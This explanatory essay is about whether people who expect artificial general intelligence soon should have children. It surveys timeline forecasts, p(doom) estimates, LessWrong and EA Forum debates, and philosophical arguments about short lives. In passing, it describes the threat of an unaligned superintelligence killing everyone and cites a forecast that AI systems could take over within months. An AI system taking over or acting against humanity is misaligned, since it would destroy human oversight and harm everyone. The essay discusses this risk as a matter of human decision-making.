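# Having Children When You Expect AGI Soon

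## Why a forecast about AI bears on having children

Some people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and many who work to make it safe, expect machines to outperform humans at nearly everything within years. Some of them also see a serious chance that such machines will kill everyone. A child conceived now would spend its early life in the period that worries them. Since about 2021, these people have argued in public about whether to have children, whether to wait, and how to raise the ones they already have. Heads of AI companies have also talked about parenthood, usually in interviews and more cheerfully.

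Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A person's timeline is their estimate of when either will arrive, and a short timeline means within about ten years. Many people with short timelines expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because AI that can do AI research could speed up the development of its successors.

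Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Developers train modern systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their goals line by line, so good behaviour in testing is rather weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do. Most people in this debate who expect a catastrophe think it would come from a superintelligence that nobody managed to align, though some worry as much about humans using AI to make weapons. Dangers on this scale are called existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

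A person's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe is informally called p(doom), and estimates vary widely. The Axios explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* puts the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10–25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, at 10–20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates differ partly because some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The difference is large for a prospective parent, because extinction would end a child's life, while a loss of control might leave the child alive in a world nobody would choose. Hinton told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling", and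 it seems fair to treat a parent's p(doom) the same way, as a report of how worried they are.

The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, writers and organisations trying to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Some work inside the companies whose products they worry about, others at universities and non-profits. Many also belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time and money. People in EA are used to asking what others lose when someone makes a large personal commitment. The community talks on blogs, podcasts and the EA Forum, but its main meeting place is LessWrong, a web forum about clear reasoning.

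LessWrong members were arguing about children long before they argued about children and AI. The site's *Family planning* page lists 28 posts, the oldest from November 2010, and no title from the first ten years mentions AI. Members debated whether children make their parents happy and whether the rich should have more of them. A 2013 post asking whether it is immoral to have children at all drew 320 comments, the most on the page. Its argument was about money that could have gone to famine relief. The first title to mention existential risk dates from February 2021, and the first to mention AI timelines from December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A member writing as Sherrinford surveyed the whole collection in November 2024. The highest-scoring post on the page is now one from February 2024 about raising children "on the eve of AI".

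### Forecasts twenty years apart

At the end of 2026 a prospective parent who looks up when AGI will arrive can find serious answers that differ by two decades.

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, are near the early end of the range. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones. The first is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They all think this will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

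What moved them most was a report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it) and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues read this as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, and then extended recent trends in several ways:

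- A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its skill at judging which research to pursue, gives July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development it has automated point to late 2027.
- Staff members' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028.

None of these projections includes further speed-up from automation. The group's fuller model does, and when the group kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold figure, the median was February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match an estimate of the speed-up in May 2026 pushed the dates later again.

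AI forecasts can change substantially within the length of a pregnancy, which matters to anyone planning a family around them. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would give up its human software engineers to keep. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in its authors' timelines. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, all of them expected one in 2027. They now inferred a speed-up from METR's report that had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model.

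*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later dates. The institute polls a standing panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). It counts a system as AGI if it is on sale, costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, and can beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panelists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave about 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the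 experts' medians gives a crude estimate of about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The milestones differ, but their definitions cannot explain a gap this wide. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a harder target than the institute's AGI because it must beat the top experts, not just the 90th percentile, yet the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds within fourteen months. The institute's requirements that the system be on sale, affordable and acknowledged by most of the panel might add a few years, but it is hard to see them adding twenty.

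Timing explains a little more. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, six months before the METR report affected other people's forecasts, and on one measure AI was already progressing faster than the panel expected. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3 hours and 24 minutes. Before the polling closed, a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

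Since then, forecasts have mostly moved earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to the METR report from the following weeks. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. Someone who takes all of these people seriously will probably see a real chance that AGI arrives before a child conceived today can walk, and a real chance that it arrives after the child has left home.

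### Forecasts against the length of a childhood

The timescales of family life are much less flexible. Pregnancy lasts nine months. Parents lose the most sleep and working time in the first two or three years, and a child takes eighteen years to reach adulthood. The fertile period is also limited, especially for women, who find it increasingly hard to conceive through their late thirties and seldom do so without medical help after their mid-forties.

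A child conceived in December 2026 would be born around September 2027. Here is how old that child would be at each forecast date. The institute's dates are all conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Date | The child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher, "likely" | Lifland and colleagues | 2027 | unborn, or under four months |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, 35–65% chance | Lifland and colleagues | before 2028 | unborn, or under four months |
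| AGI, experts' 25% point | Forecasting Research Institute | 2039 | turns 12 |
| AGI, superforecasters' median | Forecasting Research Institute | 2047 | turns 20 |
| AGI, experts' median | Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 | turns 23 |
| AGI, experts' 75% point | Forecasting Research Institute | 2065 | turns 38 |

If the institute's median forecasts are right, the child will be an adult by 2045, before AGI exists. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, almost the whole childhood will come after AGI, and the exhausting first years will begin just when safety researchers with short timelines think their work matters most.

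The two sets of dates also imply very different waits for someone who wants to see how AGI turns out before deciding whether to have children. A woman who is 33 at the end of 2026 will be about 34 when the decisive systems appear if the AI Futures Project is right, though she may need longer to learn whether things are going well. If the institute's medians are right, she will be 54 or 57, and by waiting she will have given up having children without meaning to.

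### Four questions that people run together

Public arguments about AI and parenthood often mix four questions: whether the child's life would be good, how much parenthood would take away from the parent's work, whether to wait, and how to raise children already born. Sherrinford (2024), in *Should you have children?*, similarly separates effects on the parent, the child and the world, and warns that nobody can get beyond subjective probabilities on any of them. With AI, it helps to separate the questions by what each answer depends on, because a timeline and a p(doom) affect the answers differently.

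Whether the child's life would be good depends mostly on p(doom) and on what sort of doom it is. The timeline matters only because it sets how many years the child would have before anything went wrong, and the parent's career has no bearing on the question. A parent with a p(doom) of 20% also thinks there is an 80% chance that the child would grow up in a world that escaped catastrophe, and perhaps in a far richer one. The hard cases are a happy life that ends early and a long life under bad conditions, and a person may well judge them differently.

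The effect of having a child on the parent's work is a pressing concern for the fairly small number of people whose work might change the odds that AGI goes well. How much it matters for them depends heavily on the timeline. Two less productive years are a minor loss in a career that runs until AGI arrives in 2050, but if the decisive period is 2027 and 2028, those years are nearly all the time they have to make a difference. A software engineer who has only read the forecasts and become frightened does not face this trade-off, though he may describe his decision in the same terms.

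Whether to wait depends on how quickly the uncertainty resolves compared with how quickly fertility declines. Someone can believe that a child would have a good life, and that they could be spared from their work, and still prefer to wait a year. Waiting is useful only if they might learn something that would change their decision. The AI Futures Project's revisions to its forecasts suggest that a few months can bring a lot of news. But another update may always be due next quarter, and a person who wants certainty first could keep waiting until it is too late to have a child.

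The parents of a seven-year-old face different decisions, such as whether to save for university, how hard to push the child at school, and what to say when the child asks about robots killing everyone. Timelines matter for saving and schooling because the benefits come a decade or more later. What to tell the child depends more on p(doom) and on what the child is like.

People often answer one of these questions with a reason that bears on another. The importance of a researcher's current work, for example, is no reason to think that her child would be badly off. And even if a short, happy childhood is still worth having, she would need to work out separately whether her project can do without her for a year.

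### The evidence on what people decide

Nearly everything known about how people in AI have settled these questions comes from what they have shared publicly in forum posts, essays, interviews and films. Those who write about the decision are probably people who found it hard or are comfortable with how it turned out, and the head of an AI company has commercial reasons to sound hopeful about the next generation. No one appears to have surveyed AI company staff or safety researchers about their family plans.

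The closest available survey is LessWrong's census of its own readers, *2022 Survey Results*. Of the 160 people who answered the question, 132 (82.5%) had no children. Asked whether they wanted more children, 32.6% said yes, 40.9% said no, and 26.5% were uncertain. These figures don't show that fear of AI was the reason. The respondents were volunteers from a web forum, not AI staff, and 84 of the 183 who gave a relationship status were single, which is a more ordinary reason for having no children.

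## The Salamon and Habryka debate: do children take people away from work on AI risk?

On Sunday 28 February 2021, Anna Salamon and Oliver Habryka met on Zoom to discuss whether people who care about existential risk should have children. Salamon had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley non-profit that runs workshops on clear thinking, and had spent more than a decade trying to get people involved in AI safety. Habryka ran LessWrong. Raemon, a member of his team, announced the event in *Anna and Oliver discuss Children and X-Risk*, a LessWrong post dated 26 February. People stayed on for more than three hours after the main conversation. Nobody recorded the event, because the organisers wanted everyone to feel free to talk about a delicate subject. The surviving record is a one-paragraph summary of each position, which Raemon posted in advance, and the comments underneath.

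Habryka argued that people who want to reduce existential risk will have to succeed at ambitious plans on a global scale. He said it was only an impression, but he thought most parents gave up attempting anything very ambitious. He added that children greatly reduce people's flexibility in choosing which plans and experiments to try. Parents could lose this flexibility even if they work as many hours as before. A researcher with no dependants can live on savings for a year to test an odd idea, or move to another country for a project. One commenter thought that having children strengthened their own motivation to work on existential risk, but agreed that it makes giving up income or moving abroad harder.

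Salamon thought most human activity is "fake", meaning that it is supposedly about one thing while something else steers it from moment to moment. Someone might "work on AI risk" mainly to avoid feeling afraid, or to feel busy and important, and that need would then shape every small choice about what to work on. She thought work that is less fake gets much better results, particularly on subjects where it is easy to be confused, such as AI risk. She also suspected that almost everyone has a basic desire for children or lineage, often without being very aware of it, and that people are usually more aware of it at 40 than at 30. She thought most people have a better chance of doing something real if they go along with that desire.

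Salamon and Habryka could both be right. Habryka was talking about how much people attempt, and Salamon about whether what they attempt is useful. Which matters more depends on whether AI safety researchers already know what needs doing. If they do, the main problem is lost hours and abandoned plans. If they are mostly confused, a person who works eighty hours a week on the wrong thing contributes little, and anything that keeps them honest with themselves could be worth a lot of lost time. But the link between wanting children and thinking clearly about AI is weak, and Salamon offered it only as a suspicion. Her claim that the desire is often unconscious also makes the link hard to test, because a 25-year-old who feels no wish for children may have one and not have noticed it yet.

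### What successful people's families can tell us

One commenter asked for data instead of hunches and offered some examples. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each had a first child at around 30. Jaan Tallinn apparently had children before he co-founded Skype, and the Turing Award winners David Patterson and Judea Pearl had children before making their biggest contributions. A commenter had expected most great scientists and builders to be childless, and said that learning about Musk and Hassabis had substantially changed their attitude to having children.

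Lists like this are weaker evidence than they look. Another commenter pointed out that about 85% of people have children and perhaps half of the rest are childless involuntarily, which leaves only about 7% who are childless by choice. Even if those 7% were twice as likely as everyone else to do something great, they would make up only about 13% of the people who did, and a list of ten famous names would contain one or two of them.

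Someone else made a more careful count, in a comment since deleted. They spent about an hour looking up whether each woman on Forbes magazine's 2020 list of the 100 most powerful women had children. They found probably reliable information on 95, of whom 25, or 26%, had none, compared with about 15% of women in the United States. If both figures are right and the comparison is fair, childless women are about twice as likely as mothers to reach the list. One reader, who found the result encouraging, understated this difference by saying that 26% "isn't that different from 15%". Still, nearly three-quarters of the women on the list are mothers.

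The count can't show that children held other women back. Many of the women on the list are not American, so 15% may be the wrong comparison, and some of the younger ones may have children later. Women who care most about their careers may be more likely to succeed and less likely to want children, in which case they would have done just as well even if they had had children. A demanding job can also be the reason a woman never has children. Commenters suggested that it would be better to study people who wanted children and turned out to be infertile, since infertility has much less to do with ambition. Nobody in the thread produced such a study.

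The research they did produce points to a larger cost for women, though it measures money rather than achievement. In a study of older people, unmarried women without children had 12–31% more income and about a third more wealth than unmarried mothers. Unmarried men without children had 24–33% more wealth than unmarried fathers but no more income. Married couples without children had slightly more income and about 5% more wealth than married parents. Wealth is a poor guide to work because people who never pay for children have more money left over. Income is a better guide, and among unmarried people only women showed an income gap.

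The commenter who cited this study guessed, from personal impression, that having children cuts a woman's chance of a major achievement by at least 40%, and thought the effect on men was probably weaker and much less certain. The same commenter had looked through a collection of scientists' biographies and found that about 27% of the scientists were unmarried, compared with roughly 15% of the population. The commenter had also come across a paper claiming that great scientists stop producing great work soon after they marry, but didn't trust it much. Another commenter thought it would have been easy to manipulate the numbers to get that result.

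Fathers' careers also depend on who looks after the children. One commenter noted that Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist behind the Green Revolution, travelled the world while his wife did everything at home. Another doubted that two people can raise children while both pursue intense careers. When someone offered the Obamas as a counterexample, the reply was that Michelle Obama had gone part-time and later stopped working. Couples such as the Curies managed it, but they worked on the same project.

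Habryka's claim about ambition looks more plausible for mothers than for fathers, partly because of how couples divide the work at home. One participant argued, in deliberately cold terms, that if people have 15 to 30 years to stop the world from ending, losing half of them to childcare is "a pretty big deal". That overstates the loss, because two or three exhausting years are 7% to 20% of that time, and most parents keep working through some of them.

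### Salamon on putting life on hold

Seventeen months after the debate, Salamon (2022) asked how much of ordinary life people should suspend because of AI in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* Various people had told her they were putting parts of their lives on hold because AI risk was an emergency. She thought this makes most sense when the emergency is short and people know how to deal with it. Skipping sleep may help someone with a five-hour deadline, but probably not someone with a year. Working long hours at a mind-numbing job can be reasonable for someone if it will definitely save their house.

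Salamon wrote that the most dangerous period for AI might be a couple of years away or more than thirty, and that nobody has an accurate picture of how to make it safe. The second point mattered more to her. She argued that when people don't know what will help, they do better to build skills, friendships and knowledge that would be useful in many situations than to wear themselves out on a single plan.

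She applied this to families too. She was "actively not excited" about people shelving their romantic and reproductive goals because they think AI risk makes it necessary. She called this probably the hardest to justify of her opinions in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*. She worried that people who set aside their deepest personal goals damage their ability to care about anything, including AI risk.

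In the comments, Salamon wrote that around 2016 she really wanted to try to have a child, but decided she probably shouldn't because timelines looked short and she thought she could contribute to AI safety. She questioned her own feelings with every technique she knew and consulted people around her who seemed likely to understand. Even her gut feeling seemed to favour waiting, in the hope of having a child after the singularity, the upheaval she expected superintelligence to bring. A few years later, most of the people she asked still thought the decision had worked. But she had ended up in "a sort of bleached out depression" and had difficulty caring about anything. She found it harder to try in earnest and easier to just go through the motions.

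This is Salamon's own reading of her past, and depression has many causes. People who decide to wait will usually ask themselves whether they can live with it, but her experience counts against taking much reassurance from the answer. She checked more thoroughly than most people would and, by her own account, still got the wrong answer. AGI has not arrived, and a child born in 2017 would now be nine.

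Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, disliked the way such discussions separate family life from AI risk. Parents want their children to have long, happy lives, and he thought whether they do will depend mostly on how the arrival of AGI goes. On that view, a parent who works on AI risk is also looking after their children. Salamon's story moved him towards her position on having children, though he didn't feel he was giving anything up by not having any. The harm she described comes from suppressing a wish for children, so her argument gives people who don't want children little reason to have them.

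Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, asked how much burnout would be best. He thought, without much confidence, that some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35, and that it might be right for them to try 60. Some might burn out and leave the field for good, but he thought trying could still be right, especially if many more people will want to do the work later. He didn't mention children, but new parents are the obvious example of people who can't work 60 hours.

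Salamon said she would agree with him if one engineering project were all that mattered and each person's contribution counted for only a year or two. She didn't think either was true. She didn't believe the singularity was within two years, and she thought people who keep learning could be worth more later. She added that in 2009 she had told herself she needed to work hard for only five years, maybe ten, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort, but that in 2022 she still wasn't negligible.

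Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's latest dates believes the decisive period is about a year away, so one of Salamon's two reasons no longer applies to them. Her other reason doesn't depend on the date. AI safety is still not a single project with a known plan, and a researcher who is unsure what would help gains less from extra hours. The case for postponing a child is therefore much stronger for someone with a specific, urgent job to finish than for someone still looking for a way to contribute.

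### Childlessness as a badge of dedication

Two weeks after the debate, Milan Griffes asked the EA Forum *Why do so few EAs and Rationalists have children?* ("rationalists" are people in the circle around LessWrong). He knew many people in the two communities, but only a handful who had decided to have children. Enough of them were in their thirties and forties that youth couldn't be the whole explanation. Shlegeris wanted a comparison with people of similar age, education, income and religiosity, which he expected to shrink the difference. Another member said that parents are easy to miss because they probably go to fewer meetups and post less. The same member added that housing in the San Francisco Bay Area is expensive enough to put off many people outside EA too. These explanations make the shortage of visible parents weak evidence that the community discouraged anyone from having children.

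People still argued about whether such a norm would be bad. A commenter on the Salamon and Habryka debate made two separate claims. The first was that children usually do take time and attention away from other major projects. The second was that whether someone has children is nobody else's business, and that pressure against it does harm. The commenter suspected that people who feel strongly about the second claim come to feel that the first must be false.

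In *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), Julia Wise, a mother and long-standing organiser in EA, writes that she doesn't really believe the theories that parenting makes people more productive or motivated, especially mothers. She thinks people can reasonably choose to have children even if their work suffers, or decide that they care more about the work. But she objects to a field where forgoing children becomes a signal of being a "Dedicated, High-Impact Person", a norm she calls "corrosive".

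Once childlessness earns respect, people have a reason to choose it whether or not their work requires it, which is close to what Salamon meant by fake activity. Salamon was especially nervous about people who plan to have children "after the Singularity" because that is the standard thing to say in their circle.

An EA Forum member writing as burner made a more practical argument in a May 2022 post, "Tentative Reasons You Might Be Underrating Having Kids". Burner argued that if childlessness became an unspoken requirement for being a good member of EA, many talented people would stay away and EA would get a reputation for self-importance. Many of its most productive members were parents, including the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who had six children and ran the Global Priorities Institute. One parent who replied completely agreed that frowning on children would repel talent. Another hadn't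 seen any hostility to children in EA for years and wasn't sure whom burner was arguing against. Both rejected burner's suggestion that parents can skip much of the toil with almost no downside. A young baby may need someone to feed it every two hours, day and night, for three months.

Nobody knows how many people a norm against having children would drive away from work on AI risk, but it wouldn't take many to make the norm a mistake. Suppose a parent loses a fifth of their working time for three years, which is 6% of a decade's work. Even if everyone who stayed would otherwise have become a parent, the norm would lose more work than it saved if it drove away more than about one in seventeen equally able people. Short timelines weaken this argument. If only the next two years count, the same parent loses a fifth of their remaining work, while a new recruit might barely finish training in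 time.

### Children as future alignment researchers

Some people asked whether children could instead help solve the problem. In the comments on the 2021 debate, one person suggested treating them as "a long-term investment in AI research", since children of parents who think about AI are much more likely to think about it themselves. Another commenter proposed embryo selection. During IVF, clinics can test the DNA of several embryos before choosing which to implant, and this commenter saw no technical barrier to choosing by predicted IQ. If parents who care about the long-term future started doing this early, in the 2020s, their children might make up a disproportionate share of promising AI researchers in the 2040s.

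Burner made a similar argument that didn't depend on embryo selection. Burner thought that even a small chance of a child becoming a top effective altruist could justify a substantial loss of the parent's productivity over five to ten years.

Other members of the EA Forum were doubtful. One thought that university groups would recruit far more people for the same time and money. They added that some people who had looked into the question valued work now over work a year later by more than 10%. Even at 10% a year, an hour of research 25 years from now is worth about a tenth as much as an hour today. Another member recalled evidence that parents pass on religious and political labels more reliably than behaviour, so a child might grow up to call herself an effective altruist but do very little as one.

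Timing is a bigger problem. A child conceived now who starts young might be doing independent research by about 2052, at age 25. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will overtake the best human researchers around 2027, when the child would be a newborn and unable to help, however intelligent. People who think their own work is urgent because AGI is close therefore can't also count on their children to help with alignment.

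The argument is stronger if AGI arrives later. Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply roughly a 60% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2050, when today's babies will be starting their careers. But even then, the parent is betting several years of work on one child having both the talent and the wish to do the same job. A member who replied to burner thought it a bad idea to justify having a child this way at all, because it might hurt the parent's relationship with the child or the child's mental health. The member advised basing the decision on whether you want children.

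## "Is the AI timeline too short to have children?": whether a life that may be cut short is worth starting

Someone who wants children may still be unsure about having them for fear that the children would die young. On 14 December 2022, a LessWrong member writing as Yoreth raised this problem in a post titled "Is the AI timeline too short to have children?" Yoreth had always meant to have children. In recent years Yoreth had dealt with predictions of doom by planning for futures in which AI doesn't kill everyone, since planning could make a difference only in those. But now Yoreth was nearing the age to start a family, the forecasts were becoming harder to ignore, and the thought of having children had become distressing.

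Yoreth worried that the children would suffer if AI killed everyone, and that a parent who had seen the danger coming would be to blame. Even if the deaths were painless, Yoreth couldn't see how to look at a child without mourning from the first day. The joy of childhood also seemed to Yoreth to depend on hope for the future, so the happiness of a child with no future might be "fundamentally false and devoid of meaning".

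Nine people posted answers, and most thought a child's life could be worth starting even if it might be cut short. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, wrote that he had no second child because of shorter timelines, but he was thinking largely of his work.

### Happiness without a future

Yoreth's claim about childhood drew the strongest reaction. The parent of a toddler remembered being a happy child and said the joy came entirely from things like reading books and playing games. Another member recalled that fun was reason enough to do something as a child, whereas an adult asks whether there is time for it and whether it is useful. This member had known they would grow up, but the idea felt unreal.

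One reply came from someone who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about four years and was having a child that year. They described their circle as roughly the most pessimistic of all forecasters. They thought Yoreth's view did not match most children's experience, and they were almost offended on children's behalf. Treating a child's ordinary day as lesser than an adult's seemed to them harmful in itself, and it could also lead someone not to have a child they would have been glad to have.

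This example is worth more than reassurance from someone who doubts the forecasts, because this person took the danger very seriously and was having a child anyway. But expectant parents are not neutral about whether having a child is a good idea.

The memories are convincing about small children but less so about older ones. A five-year-old can enjoy building a tower whatever happens years later, but revising for exams at sixteen makes little sense without a future, and many of a teenager's hopes are about adult life. A catastrophe at that age would take away much of what the teenager had been working towards, and one who saw it coming might well feel what Yoreth described.

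Yoreth's worry about meaning is easier to answer. Ulisse Mini pointed out that every human life is finite, as is the universe's supply of usable energy. If an ending made happiness false, nobody's happiness would be real. Another parent wrote that any idea of meaning that implies no one's happiness is worth celebrating "needs throwing out". The same parent thought a child's death at five would be sad but would not cancel the happiness that came before.

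The same parent reminded Yoreth that any children would most likely die eventually, with or without AI, and said that parents don't normally mourn this in advance. This is a good reply to the idea that a life isn't worth starting because it will end. But it doesn't address how much the length of the life matters, and most people think dying at eight is far worse than dying at eighty-five.

One member drew the opposite conclusion from the fact that everyone dies. They had never understood how anyone could be satisfied with less than a hundred years, and thought it better to create fewer people who will die until everyone can have a "billion-year adventure". On this view, AI timelines make little difference, because human lives were already much too short. But the member allowed that children might be mostly fine with having been born for a chance at a very long life.

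### When half of all children died

For most of history, around half of all children died before the age of 15. Mini asked Yoreth to imagine living then, and suggested that Yoreth would still have children even if smallpox would probably kill them. Mini thought their childhoods would be valuable even if they never grew up, and that childhood was perhaps happier on average than adulthood.

Another member replied that the two risks are different in kind. Smallpox might kill one child and spare the next, but an AI catastrophe would take all of them together. (Smallpox is contagious, so deaths within a family weren't fully independent either.)

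If a couple has six children, each with a 50% chance of dying young, three survive on average. If the deaths are independent, the chance that all six die is 1 in 64, as is the chance that all six live, so nearly all such couples lose some of their children but not all. If a single event determines whether all six die, the couple has an equal chance of losing every child and losing none.

The single event is much worse for parents who care above all that someone survives them. It may be better for parents who dread burying a child, because they either lose nobody or die along with their children. But each child has the same 50% chance of growing up in both cases. The difference therefore matters much more to the parents, and to anyone who cares whether humanity continues, than to any one child, and Yoreth was asking mainly about the child.

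Parents in earlier centuries had no reliable contraception, and many depended on their children's labour. The fact that they had children therefore doesn't show that they weighed the odds and found the lives worth starting, which weakens the comparison with the past.

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit discusses pessimists who think it wrong to inflict life's suffering on others by having children. He calls this view "fairly plausible" for earlier centuries but thinks it is less plausible now, because our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering. Someone who expects extinction within twenty years can't use this argument to justify a birth today, since it depends on humanity having successors. They can still point out that childhood in a rich country is already much safer and less painful than it was in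 1700.

One member also compared AI with climate change, linking to an essay that urged people not to give up on having children because of the climate, and thought much the same considerations applied. Another replied that the essay's main argument was that climate change wouldn't make the lives of its readers' children much worse or shorter, which can't be said of AI. Past child mortality is a closer comparison, because it did cut children's lives short.

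### How much childhood a given risk leaves

A simple calculation illustrates how much life is at stake, assuming that the risk of extinction is the same every year and that nothing else kills the child. If the probability of extinction in any decade is p, the chance that a newborn reaches 18 is (1 − p)^1.8. The expected number of years lived before 18 is 10 × (1 − (1 − p)^1.8) ÷ −ln(1 − p).

| Extinction risk per decade | Chance of reaching 18 | Expected years lived before 18 |
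|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 16.4 |
| 20% | 67% | 14.8 |
| 50% | 29% | 10.3 |
| 90% | 1.6% | 4.3 |

If the risk were about 37% per decade, a child would have about a 50% chance of reaching 15, roughly the same as most children in history. Someone who puts the risk at 10% or 20% per decade therefore expects a child today to have a much better chance than that.

The least realistic assumption is that the risk is constant. People with short timelines expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence and to fall if humanity gets through that period. Suppose there is a single 20% chance of extinction and no other danger. The child has an 80% chance of reaching 18 whenever in childhood the danger comes. The expected number of years lived before 18 is 14.6 if it comes on the first birthday and 17.8 if it comes on the seventeenth. In this example, a short timeline reduces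 the expected years of childhood by about three, while the chance of reaching 18 depends on p(doom).

Individual children's lives would also vary widely around the average. At 50% per decade, the expected childhood is 10.3 years, but some children would die as babies and 29% would become adults.

Two people could agree on every figure in the table and still make opposite decisions, because the figures don't measure whether the years would be happy, or whether happy years are a reason to start a life at all. *Should you have children?* quotes Mowshowitz, who advised worried readers in March 2023 to have children and wrote that he would "much rather exist for a bit than never exist at all". It also quotes a commenter who replied that they would love to have children but wouldn't, because they didn't want the children to die early.

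### "Would you have a baby in 2024?"

A year after Yoreth's question, on Christmas Day 2023, LessWrong member martinkunev asked "Would you have a baby in 2024?" martinkunev quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless people stop building it. Yudkowsky had asked when the last person to grow up employable at intellectual work was born, and suggested 2016 or 2020.

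Few people who replied thought a life without a job would be a bad one. One person compared this worry to the possibility of having a child with an intellectual disability, and thought that a person who would love that child is ready for one who grows up alongside smarter machines. Another didn't expect their daughter ever to have a job. They thought she would have a very satisfying life in more than half of the futures that seemed possible, partly because she wouldn't need a job.

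The boldest reply called having a child now "basically a freeroll", a gambling term for a bet you can win but can't lose. If people solve alignment, the child grows up in a kind of utopia. If they don't, and superintelligence kills everyone quickly, "it doesn't really matter" whether you had children. The writer admitted there are outcomes in between, but didn't think they gave a strong reason not to have a child you would otherwise want.

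One critic answered that a parent who expects their child to die lives with much more anguish, and that it might also matter to the child that they are going to die. The second objection seems right. A death isn't less bad for the person who dies because everybody else dies too. If the child's happy years count, they still count if the child dies early, and so does the loss of the rest of the life. The happy years might outweigh the loss, but either way "it doesn't really matter" is hard to defend. Another critic pointed out that the claim depends on a sudden end, and that in many other futures people survive while the world gets steadily worse.

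The parent of a four-year-old made a better argument for a similar conclusion. The parent argued that if the child lived to 20 and then died in an AI apocalypse, he would still have had 20 more good years than if his parents hadn't had him. This argument counts the child's life as a benefit instead of ignoring his death. Someone replied by questioning whether it makes sense to compare the wellbeing of a person who exists with that of one who never does, but didn't pursue the question.

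When one parent asked their nine-year-old and seven-year-old, both said they were very glad to have been born even if everyone dies in the next few years. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise reports that her older children told her much the same. These are only a few children answering their own parents, and a seven-year-old may not understand what the end of the world would involve. But their answers fit what adults in the earlier thread remembered, and they count against the idea that a child needs a long future to value being alive.

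A woman expecting her second child in January recalled that before her first was born, she had assumed a baby wouldn't be worth having if the world ended within a few years, because she would be less happy and most of the benefit to the child would come later. A month after the birth, she suddenly felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. Her experience is better evidence of what a baby can mean to a mother than of whether one month of life is good for a baby.

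### Compared with what?

A couple who wait for a safer time to have a child will have a different child, which complicates the natural thought that it would be unfair to a child to be born now and kinder to wait. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, builds on the fact that who we are depends on when our parents conceived us. If your mother had conceived in a different month, a different egg and sperm would have met and you would never have existed.

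His best-known example is a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start with lifelong effects, but his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she could have given a child a better start, but it would have been a different child, and this one would never have existed. The non-identity problem is the puzzle of how an act can wrong a person who would not have existed without it.

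A child conceived in December 2026 can't be born in 2040 instead, after superintelligence has turned out to be safe. The alternative to a life that may be cut short is no life, so someone who says the birth harms the child has to argue that the life would be worse than nothing, or find another basis for the objection. Few people would say that eight happy years and a sudden death are worse than nothing.

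Parfit thought there was still an objection to the girl's choice. He suggested that when the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. By this principle, her choice can be worse without harming anyone, if the child she has is worse off than the child she could have had later.

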